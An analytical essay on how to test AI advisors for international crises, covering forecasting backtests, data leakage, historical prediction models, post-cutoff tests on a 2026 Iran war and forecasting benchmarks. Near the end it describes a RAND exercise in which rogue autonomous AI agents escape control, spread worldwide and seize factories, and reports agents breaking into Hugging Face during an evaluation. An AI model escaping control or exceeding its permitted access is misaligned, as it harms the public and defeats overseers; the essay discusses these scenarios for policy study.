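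There were fewer than 29,000 separate events, because specialists and outsiders made predictions about the same topics. But the study was large enough to compare groups of forecasters with each other and with simple rules. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating forecasts based only on how often such events usually happen, at least for leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

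The 2023 paper also shows how fragile a conclusion about rare events can be. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and specialists did better than generalists. The researchers found that this advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. An evaluator with 20 crises could run the same check by changing one outcome at a time and seeing whether the ranking of the advisors changes.

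Tetlock's results also suggest that coin-tossing is too weak a baseline for judging an AI advisor. If the answer to 80% of the standard questions is "no", a program that always answers "no" will get about 16 out of 20 right.

### A test that someone could run

The American records could support one reasonably large test. An evaluator could start with the 58 documented cases and, if the files are good enough, add the ten near crises on Iakhnis and James's list that involved the United States and began between 1953 and 1979, for a total of 68 candidates. The evaluator should publish the list, the rules for including a case, the questions and the scoring method before running any advisor.

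A random draw would then assign 12 crises to practice and 56 to the final test. Developers could use the practice cases as often as they liked, but would have to record how many versions they tried. Each advisor would answer ten standard questions on each of the other 56 crises, and would take this test only once. At a within-crisis correlation of 0.3, the 560 answers would be equivalent to about 151 independent ones. That should be enough to distinguish an advisor that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, though 151 is an optimistic figure because many of the crises were in Indochina.

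Every advisor should answer the same questions as these baselines:

- a program that always gives the historical frequency, calculated only from crises before the as-of date
- the same AI model with the question but no documents, to measure what it gets from memory and wording
- the same model with the documents and a one-line prompt, to measure what the developer's work has added
- the forecasts that intelligence agencies made at the time, wherever they answered the same question

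None of this prevents leakage, and a current model will have read about nearly all of these crises. The design therefore suits a model trained only on text from before the crises, or cases disguised well enough to pass a recognition test. It covers only one country during the Cold War and can't detect small differences between advisors. Once developers have seen the results, the 56 crises can't be used for another final test, so the next one would need files from other governments or from presidents after 1979.

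## What became of earlier programs said to be validated on political history?

Political scientists tested forecasting programs on past events long before language models existed. These programs contained only the numbers and rules that researchers put in, not a memory of how each crisis ended. But the researchers knew the outcomes, and in some cases information about them got into the data. Other programs did well only because their developers compared them with weak baselines.

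### Crisiscom and the outbreak of war in 1914

In the 1960s, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Allan Kessler built Crisiscom, a computer simulation of how national leaders process information when they confront each other. Each simulated leader had a stable store of past experience and received a flow of new messages. The program recorded how his attention shifted and how his feelings towards the other parties changed. The main test simulated Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia during the week the First World War broke out.

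A match with the history of one week can't support Pool and Kessler's claim that this replicated the two men's minds. Nobody measured what the Kaiser was paying attention to each day, so a reader can compare the output only with surviving documents and historians' interpretations of them. Many other sets of rules would probably have fitted the same week equally well. Unlike some of Hermann and Hermann's human players, the computer could not recognise 1914, but its programmers knew that the week had ended in war. A better test would have been to run the same rules on a crisis the programmers had not studied.

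### The model with a 90% record

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has a much longer record to point to. His "expected utility" model predicts how a dispute over policy will end when the parties can bargain with or threaten each other. As Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, it needs three numbers for each party, which usually come from experts on the country:

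- the party's position on a scale of possible outcomes
- its potential influence over the others
- the salience of the issue, meaning how much priority the party gives it

Each party then considers every other party and decides whether to challenge its position. For party A, the expected value of challenging party B is

S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win),

where S is the salience of the issue to B, which the model treats as the chance that B resists. P is the chance that A prevails if B does resist, and it depends on the influence of both parties and their likely supporters. U is the value A puts on each result. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, B has a 50% chance of resisting, and A would then have a 60% chance of winning. A challenge is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If leaving B alone is worth only 0.6, A makes the challenge. The program repeats this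 for every pair, from both parties' points of view, and uses the results to predict where the dispute will settle.

The best-known claim about the model is that it was right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the figure to Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who published accounts of the agency's use of the model in 1995 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita admits that the figure's exact meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the published assessments don't specify how they measured accuracy.

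Kesten Green, who ran the role-playing experiments on disguised conflicts, noticed that the experts who supplied the numbers were also right about 90% of the time, which suggests that the program added little. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out another of Feder's results. Feder distinguished forecasts that were merely on target from those that hit the "bull's eye". The program hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

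If these figures are sound, the program made better forecasts from the experts' knowledge than the experts did. But outsiders can't verify the figures without a full list of the forecasts and outcomes, and the rule for what counted as a bull's eye.

Philip Tetlock raised two other objections in a 2009 book review. A 90% success rate is no achievement when the outcome is easy to predict, as it is for a meteorologist who predicts no rain in Phoenix. Beating individual experts isn't hard either, because averaging forecasts often beats them too.

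Bueno de Mesquita (2010) answered him in *Judging Judgment*. He lists 18 questions to which analysts had applied the model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. He adds that peer-reviewed publications had printed or accepted hundreds of his and others' forecasts before the outcomes were known. The questions are harder than predicting dry weather in Phoenix, but the list doesn't show how often the model was right. The published forecasts are better evidence because anyone can score them and the failures stay on record.

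### Does the model beat an average of its own inputs?

Researchers have directly tested Tetlock's point about averaging. The experts' numbers are enough to make a simple forecast without game theory, by averaging the parties' positions, weighted by influence times salience. Suppose a ministry wants an outcome of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, with an influence of 80 and a salience of 50. The army wants 90, with an influence of 60 and a salience of 100. Their weights are 4,000 and 6,000, so the forecast is 62.

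The political scientist Christopher Achen found that this average predicted European Union decisions about as well as, or better than, any of the complex models in a large comparison. Bueno de Mesquita repeated the test with his original model and a new one, which adds a measure of each party's willingness to compromise. The table shows the average error on the 100-point scale when every government counts as equally influential.

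| EU issues | Original model | New model | Weighted average of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 in the main dataset | 30.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| The 37 of these with no existing policy to fall back on | 29.4 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| 9 further issues with data on willingness to compromise | 21.5 | 8.9 | 11.8 |

Bueno de Mesquita objects that he designed his models for disputes in which the parties can coerce each other, whereas EU governments mostly cooperate and trade votes over many years. This is a reasonable objection to the result for all 162 issues. But he picked out the 37 because they came closer to what his models assume, and on those the original model, which is the one the 90% figure refers to, still had an error 10 points larger than the simple average's.

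The new model did better than the average on both smaller sets, though nine issues are very few. On the full set, he had to give every party the same value for willingness to compromise, which probably made the new model's forecasts worse. He reports that a rival bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 on the 162 issues.

*Judging Judgment* describes another test, similar to the backtests proposed for AI advisors. Bueno de Mesquita gave the new model data from 1980 and had it forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. During the 1980s, it did worse than a prediction that nothing would change. From about 1990 it did better, as many countries became more democratic.

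He stresses that the model had no information from after 1980. That is true of its data, but its design draws on theories of political survival that he and his colleagues published in 2003 and 2009, when he already knew how the Cold War had ended. He may not have adjusted anything to fit that outcome, but the test can't rule it out. The forecasts about Pakistan and the Copenhagen climate summit in his 2009 book don't have this problem, because he published them before the events. He judged them accurate himself, and readers could check his judgment.

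### The Political Instability Task Force

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, tried to predict which stable countries were about to become unstable. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes its model, which predicts the start of civil wars, the failure of democracies, state collapse and mass killings by governments two years ahead. The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. More elaborate methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

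To build the model, the researchers compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. The model classified just over 80% of each group correctly. But outbreaks made up a quarter of this sample, compared with about 2% of all the years studied across the world's countries.

They then ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the weight of each factor from earlier data, ranked the eligible countries by risk, and treated the top fifth as warnings. Each case in the table is one country in one year.

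| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model gave a warning for 18 of the 21 outbreaks, and 1,010 of its 1,246 forecasts (81%) were right. A program that always predicted stability would have been right 1,225 times (98%) while missing every outbreak. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when outbreaks are rare.

The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common outbreaks are. Suppose a model classifies 80% of outbreaks and 80% of stable cases correctly. In a sample of 100 cases with 25 outbreaks, it gives 20 correct warnings and 15 false ones, so 57% of its warnings are right. In a sample of 1,000 with 20 outbreaks, it gives 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so fewer than 8% are right. In the Task Force's own test, 7% of warnings were right.

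The model was still informative. Instability followed about 7% of the warnings but only 0.3% of the other cases, so the risk was roughly 24 times as high after a warning. A government could sensibly use such warnings to decide which countries its analysts should study more closely, but they would be a poor reason to evacuate an embassy.

The test was also less independent than it looks. The researchers estimated the weights from earlier data, but they had chosen the four factors using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 outbreaks in the test. Only the other four outbreaks were new to them, and the model gave a warning for three of those.

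The model's accuracy later fell significantly, according to a re-examination summarised in PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 explain only part of the decline. The re-examination concludes that the causes of instability have changed over time. Another possible reason is that the researchers chose the factors already knowing what had happened in most of the test decade, which would have made the original score too high. Goldstone and colleagues had posted their data and code, so other researchers could investigate such questions.

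The US defence research agency, DARPA, funded a related programme called the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which used large collections of coded news reports to forecast events such as rebellions month by month. In a set of slides, the forecasting consultancy Parus Analytics rates the accuracy of both programmes as similar to that of "superforecasters", the best performers in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. The comparison is hard to interpret because the tournaments used different questions from the programmes, and some questions are much easier than others.

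The slides report roughly 80% accuracy for the Task Force's two-year forecasts, measured by the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that became unstable than to one that did not. Guessing and always predicting stability both score 50%, so a model can't score well just because outbreaks are rare. But the AUC doesn't show how many warnings will be false.

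### The civil-war models that stopped winning

From about 2016, several political scientists reported that complex machine-learning models were far better at predicting civil war than logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked these claims in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Of the 124 papers they began with, 12 predicted civil war, tested their predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12, all published in leading journals, had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were superior.

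Three of these studies (Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang) reported AUC scores. For each study, the table compares the best complex model with the regression that did best after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

| Study | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Regression, reported | Regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
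| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The advantage of the complex models disappeared in the first two studies and shrank to 0.01 in the third. When Kapoor and Narayanan tested Wang's models only on years after the training period, the regression did better on those years too.

The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) explains what had gone wrong. Muchlinski and colleagues had many gaps in their data, so they used a program to estimate the missing values. They ran it on the training and test data together, and included whether each country had gone to war. If the figure for a country's dependence on farm exports was missing, for example, the program based its estimate partly on whether war had broken out. As a result, the test data contained clues to the answers.

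Muchlinski and colleagues' random forest benefited more from these clues than logistic regression did, because the estimated values for peaceful countries fell in a narrow range. A random forest combines many decision trees and can learn that countries within a certain range are peaceful, while a logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls as a value increases. More than 95% of the values in the test data were also missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all, so even the corrected scores for this study deserve little weight.

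The error was hard to find. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' methods missed it, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski's team released in response. Wang reused the team's completed dataset despite having written one of the critiques, and Colaresi and Mahmood reused it too.

In the fourth study, Kaufman and colleagues gave their models facts that exist only once a war has started, such as its estimated duration. The best reported accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 86.1% for always predicting peace. After correction, the best model was 97.5% accurate, the same as predicting that each country would remain at war or at peace as it had been the year before.

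An evaluator who filled the gaps in Kennedy's papers from later memoirs would be repeating Muchlinski and colleagues' error.

Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of the papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data containing only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the paper's other models.

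These problems also occur outside political science. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage, a count they regard as a minimum. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage whenever they publish a result of this kind. Researchers would then have to state why each piece of data was legitimate, but readers would still need the code and data to check the answers.

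### What made a claim checkable

VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, avoids many of these problems by publishing its forecasts in advance. Every month it predicts deaths in armed conflict for up to three years ahead, and anyone can compare the predictions with the later counts. Its developers can improve the system as they learn more, but they can't change forecasts they have already published.

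Most countries have no deaths from armed conflict in most months, so even forecasts published in advance need to be compared with a simple rule, such as predicting that next month will be like this one. Such a comparison changed the conclusions of both the EU test and the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

Sharing code and data matters most when the outcomes are already known. According to the preprint, nobody could have found the errors in the four civil-war studies just by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them only because the materials for those studies were available, which was not true of three other studies that met their criteria. The CIA's experience with Bueno de Mesquita's model covers far more forecasts than any of these studies, but it is harder to evaluate because most published accounts don't define what counted as a correct forecast.

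The developer of an AI advisor would have to publish the exact model version, the information package, the prompts and every answer, including those from failed attempts. Saved answers are especially important for a commercial model, because the company may change or withdraw it before anyone can repeat the test.

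## How do models do on crises that began after their training?

A model's training data can't include the outcome of a crisis that began after its training. In a live test, the evaluator records the model's answers before anyone knows what will happen. In a post-cutoff test, the evaluator questions the model once the outcome is known, using a model whose training ended before the crisis began. The post-cutoff test is quicker, but hindsight can still enter through the documents, the questions and the graders.

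The results of either test can be compared with a backtest. Suppose an advisor beats a simple baseline, such as the historical frequency of war, by 0.10 in Brier score on past crises but by only 0.01 on new ones. The obvious explanation is that it remembered how the past crises ended, but the new crises may also have been harder, a problem Zhang and Stadie encountered in ForecastBench data. Whatever the cause, the result on new crises is the better guide to how the advisor would do on the next one.

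### Eleven moments in the war with Iran

A study from March 2026 tested five models on the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February, after the models' training had ended. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the naming of a new Supreme Leader.

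For each point, they gave the models news articles from before the event, newest first, up to about 120,000 tokens. They left in repetitive and conflicting reports like those a real analyst would have faced. The models then answered 42 checkable questions once each, giving probabilities.

The score was one minus the average error, so a forecast of 80% scored 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

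| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping, oil and gas | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war and Iran's retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries, nuclear risks | 13 | 0.67 |
| Iran's new leadership and signals about talks | 7 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that models trace economic and logistical effects more reliably than they judge the intentions of many political actors. After attacks on oil tankers, for example, Claude pointed out that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships. But the models' average estimate of the chance that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was 82%, and Iran had not left when the researchers checked at least a week later.

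That conclusion is plausible, but some of the economic questions were also easier. For example, it was easy to predict that gas importers would look for other suppliers after Qatar stopped production. The groups are also so small that removing the treaty question alone would raise the score for the war's spread from 0.67 to about 0.71.

The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence, unlike the Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because it was cautious. It scored 0.63, while the others scored 0.73 to 0.75.

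All 42 questions concern one conflict over eight days. If the results on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.3, the 42 answers provide about as much information as three independent ones. The study also has no human forecasts for comparison, so it can't show whether a good analyst would have done better.

One published answer suggests that later news leaked into the articles the researchers gave the models. They asked five models whether Iran would retaliate, using articles from before the first strikes. Claude wrote that Iran had already hit American bases in five countries and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as Supreme Leader, a succession the study dates to 3 March. Claude can't have learned this in training, so the most likely explanation is that news sites had updated old pages before the researchers downloaded them. Claude gave a 95% chance of retaliation,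 the highest of the five. The other models received the same articles, but their answers to this question show no sign of the later news.

The models' answers weren't always consistent either. On 27 February they put the chance of American strikes on Iran at between 75% and 90%. When asked separately how the crisis would end, all five expected a fairly quick diplomatic settlement and treated the military build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. A president who read only one of these answers could have misunderstood what the advisor expected.

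### The memo on attacking Iran

The World Peace Foundation memo, which Claude wrote under an instruction to use nothing from after 26 February, concerns the same war. Alex de Waal, who runs research programmes at the foundation, specified an attack that would begin by killing the Supreme Leader. Claude described four scenarios:

- rapid political collapse in Iran (10–15%)
- a prolonged regional war (40–50%)
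- a stalemate that strengthens Iran's hardliners (35–45%)
- a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards (close to zero)

According to the memo, Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American and Gulf facilities before the military situation became clear, and the United States and Israel would disagree about targets and when to stop. The memo included advice that the president consider sabotage, sanctions and other alternatives before attacking. Within days of the real attack, Iran had struck Gulf states and shipping through the strait had almost stopped.

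De Waal's essay appeared after the attack and gives neither the date of the exercise nor the version of Claude, so we can't tell whether Claude wrote the memo on 26 February. If Claude did, the memo would be impressive. De Waal checked that every source in the memo dated from 26 February or before, but if Claude searched the web, it may have retrieved later reports without citing them. The training data of a recent enough version could also have covered the war.

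The prompt also revealed part of the answer, because the opening strikes did kill the Supreme Leader. Someone writing two days earlier might have asked about a limited attack on nuclear sites instead.

Claude may still have reached its warning without knowing the outcome. Analysts had long discussed a closure of the strait, and three of the five models in the other study put the chance that Iran would try to disrupt shipping there at 85% or more on 28 February. We can't tell from the exercise which explanation is right, though a copy of the memo saved on 26 February would have settled the question.

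### Models against skilled forecasters

Live tests of short factual forecasts are much larger, and models have improved quickly on them. In ForecastBench's first comparison, in 2024, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 in Brier score. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

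The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when a group of 39 superforecasters answered once. The institute estimates statistically how they would compare on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute also warns that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

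FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a fairer comparison because people and programs answer the same new questions in the same season. The latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places. Their lead over the programs had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

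These results deserve more weight than claims based on questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, discusses AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 in a backtest against the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's live test compared it with market prices rather than with superforecasters, and covered only 64 questions, which its developers acknowledge are too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

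Little of this evidence concerns international crises. In each ForecastBench round, 250 of the 500 questions come from five data sources, and only one, ACLED, records armed conflict. The others supply economic statistics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. The remaining 250 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Some of these questions concern foreign policy, but Good Judgment points out that they also include one about whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

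Forecasters answering the market questions also see a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with that price. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

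A president in a crisis may find a market price for the chance of war, but probably not for what would follow a blockade rather than an air strike. Estimating that requires a conditional forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

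Leaders need more than an accurate probability. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they also have to know why an outcome is likely and what would change the odds. He works with an AI forecasting company and thinks models could make forecasts more useful in this way because they can answer follow-up questions cheaply. Tournament scores don't measure whether models provide this benefit.

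### Why a live record of crises grows slowly

The International Crisis Behavior dataset averages about five crises a year. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years to run a live test on 56 crises, the number in the historical design described earlier. Some outcomes would take even longer to score, such as whether a settlement lasts five years.

Developers replace models much faster than that. GPT-5.4 was a current model in March 2026, and by September researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra. A long record is therefore better evidence about a developer's methods than about the model on sale today. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few crises would show whether the record still applies to the new one.

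Outside researchers also lack the secret files. In the Iran study, the models had to guess from newspapers whether the president would order a US attack. A White House advisor would see the military plans and intelligence reports, and would need to forecast Iran's response. Only a government could run a live test with that material, and it might never publish the results.

Acting on an advisor's forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose an advisor puts the chance that Iran will close the strait at 60%, the president calls off an attack because of the warning, and the strait stays open. The forecast scores poorly because the warning worked, so the advisor should give separate forecasts, say 90% if the United States attacks and 5% if it doesn't. The evaluator can then score the 5% forecast, but the more important 90% forecast remains untested.

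### Sealing advice while a crisis is under way

Evaluators can start a better record now by saving models' advice, with dates, during real crises. They should decide beforehand what counts as a crisis, for example any dispute in which a government orders its embassy staff to leave. They should then include every case that meets that definition, even those that end quietly and nobody would later think to study.

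The evaluator gives the advisor the latest file at fixed intervals and asks for a memo with forecasts for each option. The evaluator saves the memo with the model version, the prompts and the exact text of every document. Saving the documents at the time keeps later page updates, like those that probably affected the Iran study, out of the record.

The memo can stay secret until the crisis is over. To prove that nobody has altered it, the evaluator publishes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single character produces a different code, and writing another memo with the same code should be practically impossible. Once the memo is public, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

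A hash proves that a memo existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A developer could seal four memos predicting four different outcomes and later open the one that came true. An independent body should therefore keep a numbered register of every sealed memo and fix in advance when each will be opened.

Sealing also helps with grading. Experts can mark the memos before anyone knows the ending, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can't affect their marks. After the crisis, the evaluator can check whether the memos the experts rated highly also contained the better forecasts. If not, the experts were probably rewarding the wrong qualities. Human advisers could also seal memos based on the same file, which would provide the human comparison that the Iran study lacks.

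That study's answers are a partial example. The researchers asked every model five open questions at each of the 11 points, including how the war would end, and are releasing the replies. The war was still going on when they wrote the paper, so nobody could have adjusted the replies to fit its ending.

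## Would success on past crises carry over to a crisis involving advanced AI?

The war with Iran was new to the models, but it was a familiar kind of crisis. A leader may also need advice on a crisis with no close precedent, such as AI agents that have escaped their developer's control and are spreading through computers around the world. Relying on a historical score there means inferring, from good advice on disputes between human governments, that the advisor will also do well when one of the parties is an AI system. The inference depends on four assumptions:

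- The score came from skill, not from memory of the outcomes.
- The new crisis calls for the same skill.
- What the advisor learned about cause and effect still holds, or the advisor notices where it doesn't.
- The advisor is as careful and honest in the real crisis as it was in the test.

### What would stay the same

Much of an AI crisis would still be about people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In every run, they debated who was responsible and whether more attacks were coming, and in two runs they discussed how the public would react. Most of this would have been familiar to Kennedy's advisers.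 An advisor that can judge a rival government's intentions from ambiguous intelligence would be useful here, whatever had caused the attack.

Research on human forecasters also supports transfer. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Skill was "surprisingly consistent over time", so a good record was some guide to later accuracy. Sceptics had expected luck to explain most of the differences between forecasters. The best forecasters were more open-minded and better at finding patterns, which should help on almost any subject. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that the top performers stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports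 that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy.

These results are about people, who carry their reasoning ability and working habits from one subject to the next. A language model's skill may vary more between subjects. An evaluator could check this by testing whether the models that do best on economic questions also do best on questions about wars.

Evidence on AI itself is less encouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would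 reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%.

The four measures are closely related, so a single misjudgment about the pace of AI could explain the errors on all of them. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so a good forecasting record didn't show whose risk estimates to trust.

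### When an old rule stops working

A common lesson of the missile crisis is to give the other side time and a way to retreat without humiliation. This makes sense when the other side is a government with something to lose. In the second half of RAND's exercise, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide, had begun taking control of factories, and did not communicate.

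Delay would probably help the agents. Kennedy deliberated for six days before announcing the blockade. If the number of copies of an agent doubled every 12 hours, there would be 4,096 times as many after six days. Offering the agents a way out would also be difficult, since nobody knew what they wanted. The players said they needed to understand a rogue agent's motivations better before they could try to communicate with it.

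The right response also depended on what caused the crisis. If China had attacked, the players thought the United States should pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They judged these responses incompatible. An advisor with an excellent record on disputes between states might lean towards blaming China, because states caused nearly every crisis in its test.

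Experience of past crises can therefore do harm. Suppose an advisor picks the better of two options 80% of the time in crises that work like past ones, but only 30% of the time when its rules mislead it. If *t* is the chance that the new crisis works like past ones, the advisor's overall chance of being right is

0.8t + 0.3(1 − t).

This equals 50% when *t* is 0.4. If *t* is lower, the leader would do better to toss a coin. A historical test can estimate the 80% but gives no information about the 30% or *t*.

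Some small precedents for a crisis involving advanced AI now exist. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Evaluators could use such incidents to test models trained before they happened, though no government had to decide whether to go to war over them.

### Advice by analogy in 1965

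Human advisers also struggle to tell which lessons apply. One well-documented example is the American decision to send large forces to Vietnam in 1965, which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined in *Analogies at War*. Some people had suggested that the United States was heading for the same defeat France had suffered there in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, rejected the comparison in a memo reproduced by Digital History as *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He pointed out that France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war, whereas the United States was helping a government that had asked for help, and 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

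Most of these differences were real, but some depended on how long each war had lasted, because Bundy was comparing France at the end of its war with the United States near the beginning of its own. His troop figures should also have worried him. He counted as many as 194,000 Viet Cong against 320,000 American and South Vietnamese troops, but left North Vietnam's army of over 300,000 "in the background". Including it would have given the other side far more troops, and France had lost even with 470,000 troops against 350,000.

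Three weeks later, Johnson's advisers met to discuss sending more troops. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned of a long war that the United States could not win. Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to be ambassador in Saigon, replied that a third world war was more likely if the United States stayed out, and he compared staying out to "our indolence at Munich", where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938.

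The United States withdrew its troops in 1973, North Vietnam won two years later, and no world war followed. Ball's forecast of a long and unsuccessful war was right, though this doesn't prove what an earlier withdrawal would have led to. He too had argued from history, using France's experience and public opinion during the Korean War, so an evaluator shouldn't mark an advisor down simply for using analogies.

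Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course on the uses of history in policymaking, offer a better standard. In ProPublica's *Our Goal Should Be to Crush the Curve* (2020), Harvey Fineberg, a public-health expert, recalls that they wanted people to ask first exactly how the present is like the past and how it is unlike it. Bundy did ask this, but Vietnam suggests also asking which differences will last.

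Fineberg was discussing the swine flu scare of 1976, when experts judged that a virus found among soldiers at Fort Dix was similar to the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Swine Flu Affair*, more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the disease never reappeared. The similarity was a reason to prepare, but it didn't show how likely an epidemic was.

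Advice about AI already relies on analogies of this kind. RAND researchers propose a strategy for advanced AI based on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. An advisor assessing that strategy should point out, for instance, that satellites could count missile silos but can't count copies of a program.

A backtest on 1965 wouldn't show whether a current model can reason like this, because the model could simply repeat decades of criticism of the Munich analogy.

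### Holding out nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons allow a partial test of whether success carries over to a new kind of crisis, because they suddenly changed what a war between great powers could do. A developer would train a model only on text from before 1945, and an evaluator would then ask it about crises between nuclear powers. The training text would cover alliances, bluffs and blockades, but not nuclear deterrence.

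The evaluator would first have to describe the weapon, including how much of a city one bomb destroys, how long a missile takes to arrive and how many each side has. The description should contain only physical facts. A sentence such as "neither side can attack without being destroyed in return" would give away a conclusion the model is supposed to reach. A good advisor should also work out that missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground give both sides a reason to fire first.

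Text from before the cutoff would still mention atomic energy and weapons. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and by 1939 newspapers were discussing the splitting of uranium. The model can legitimately know this, since someone in 1944 could have known it too.

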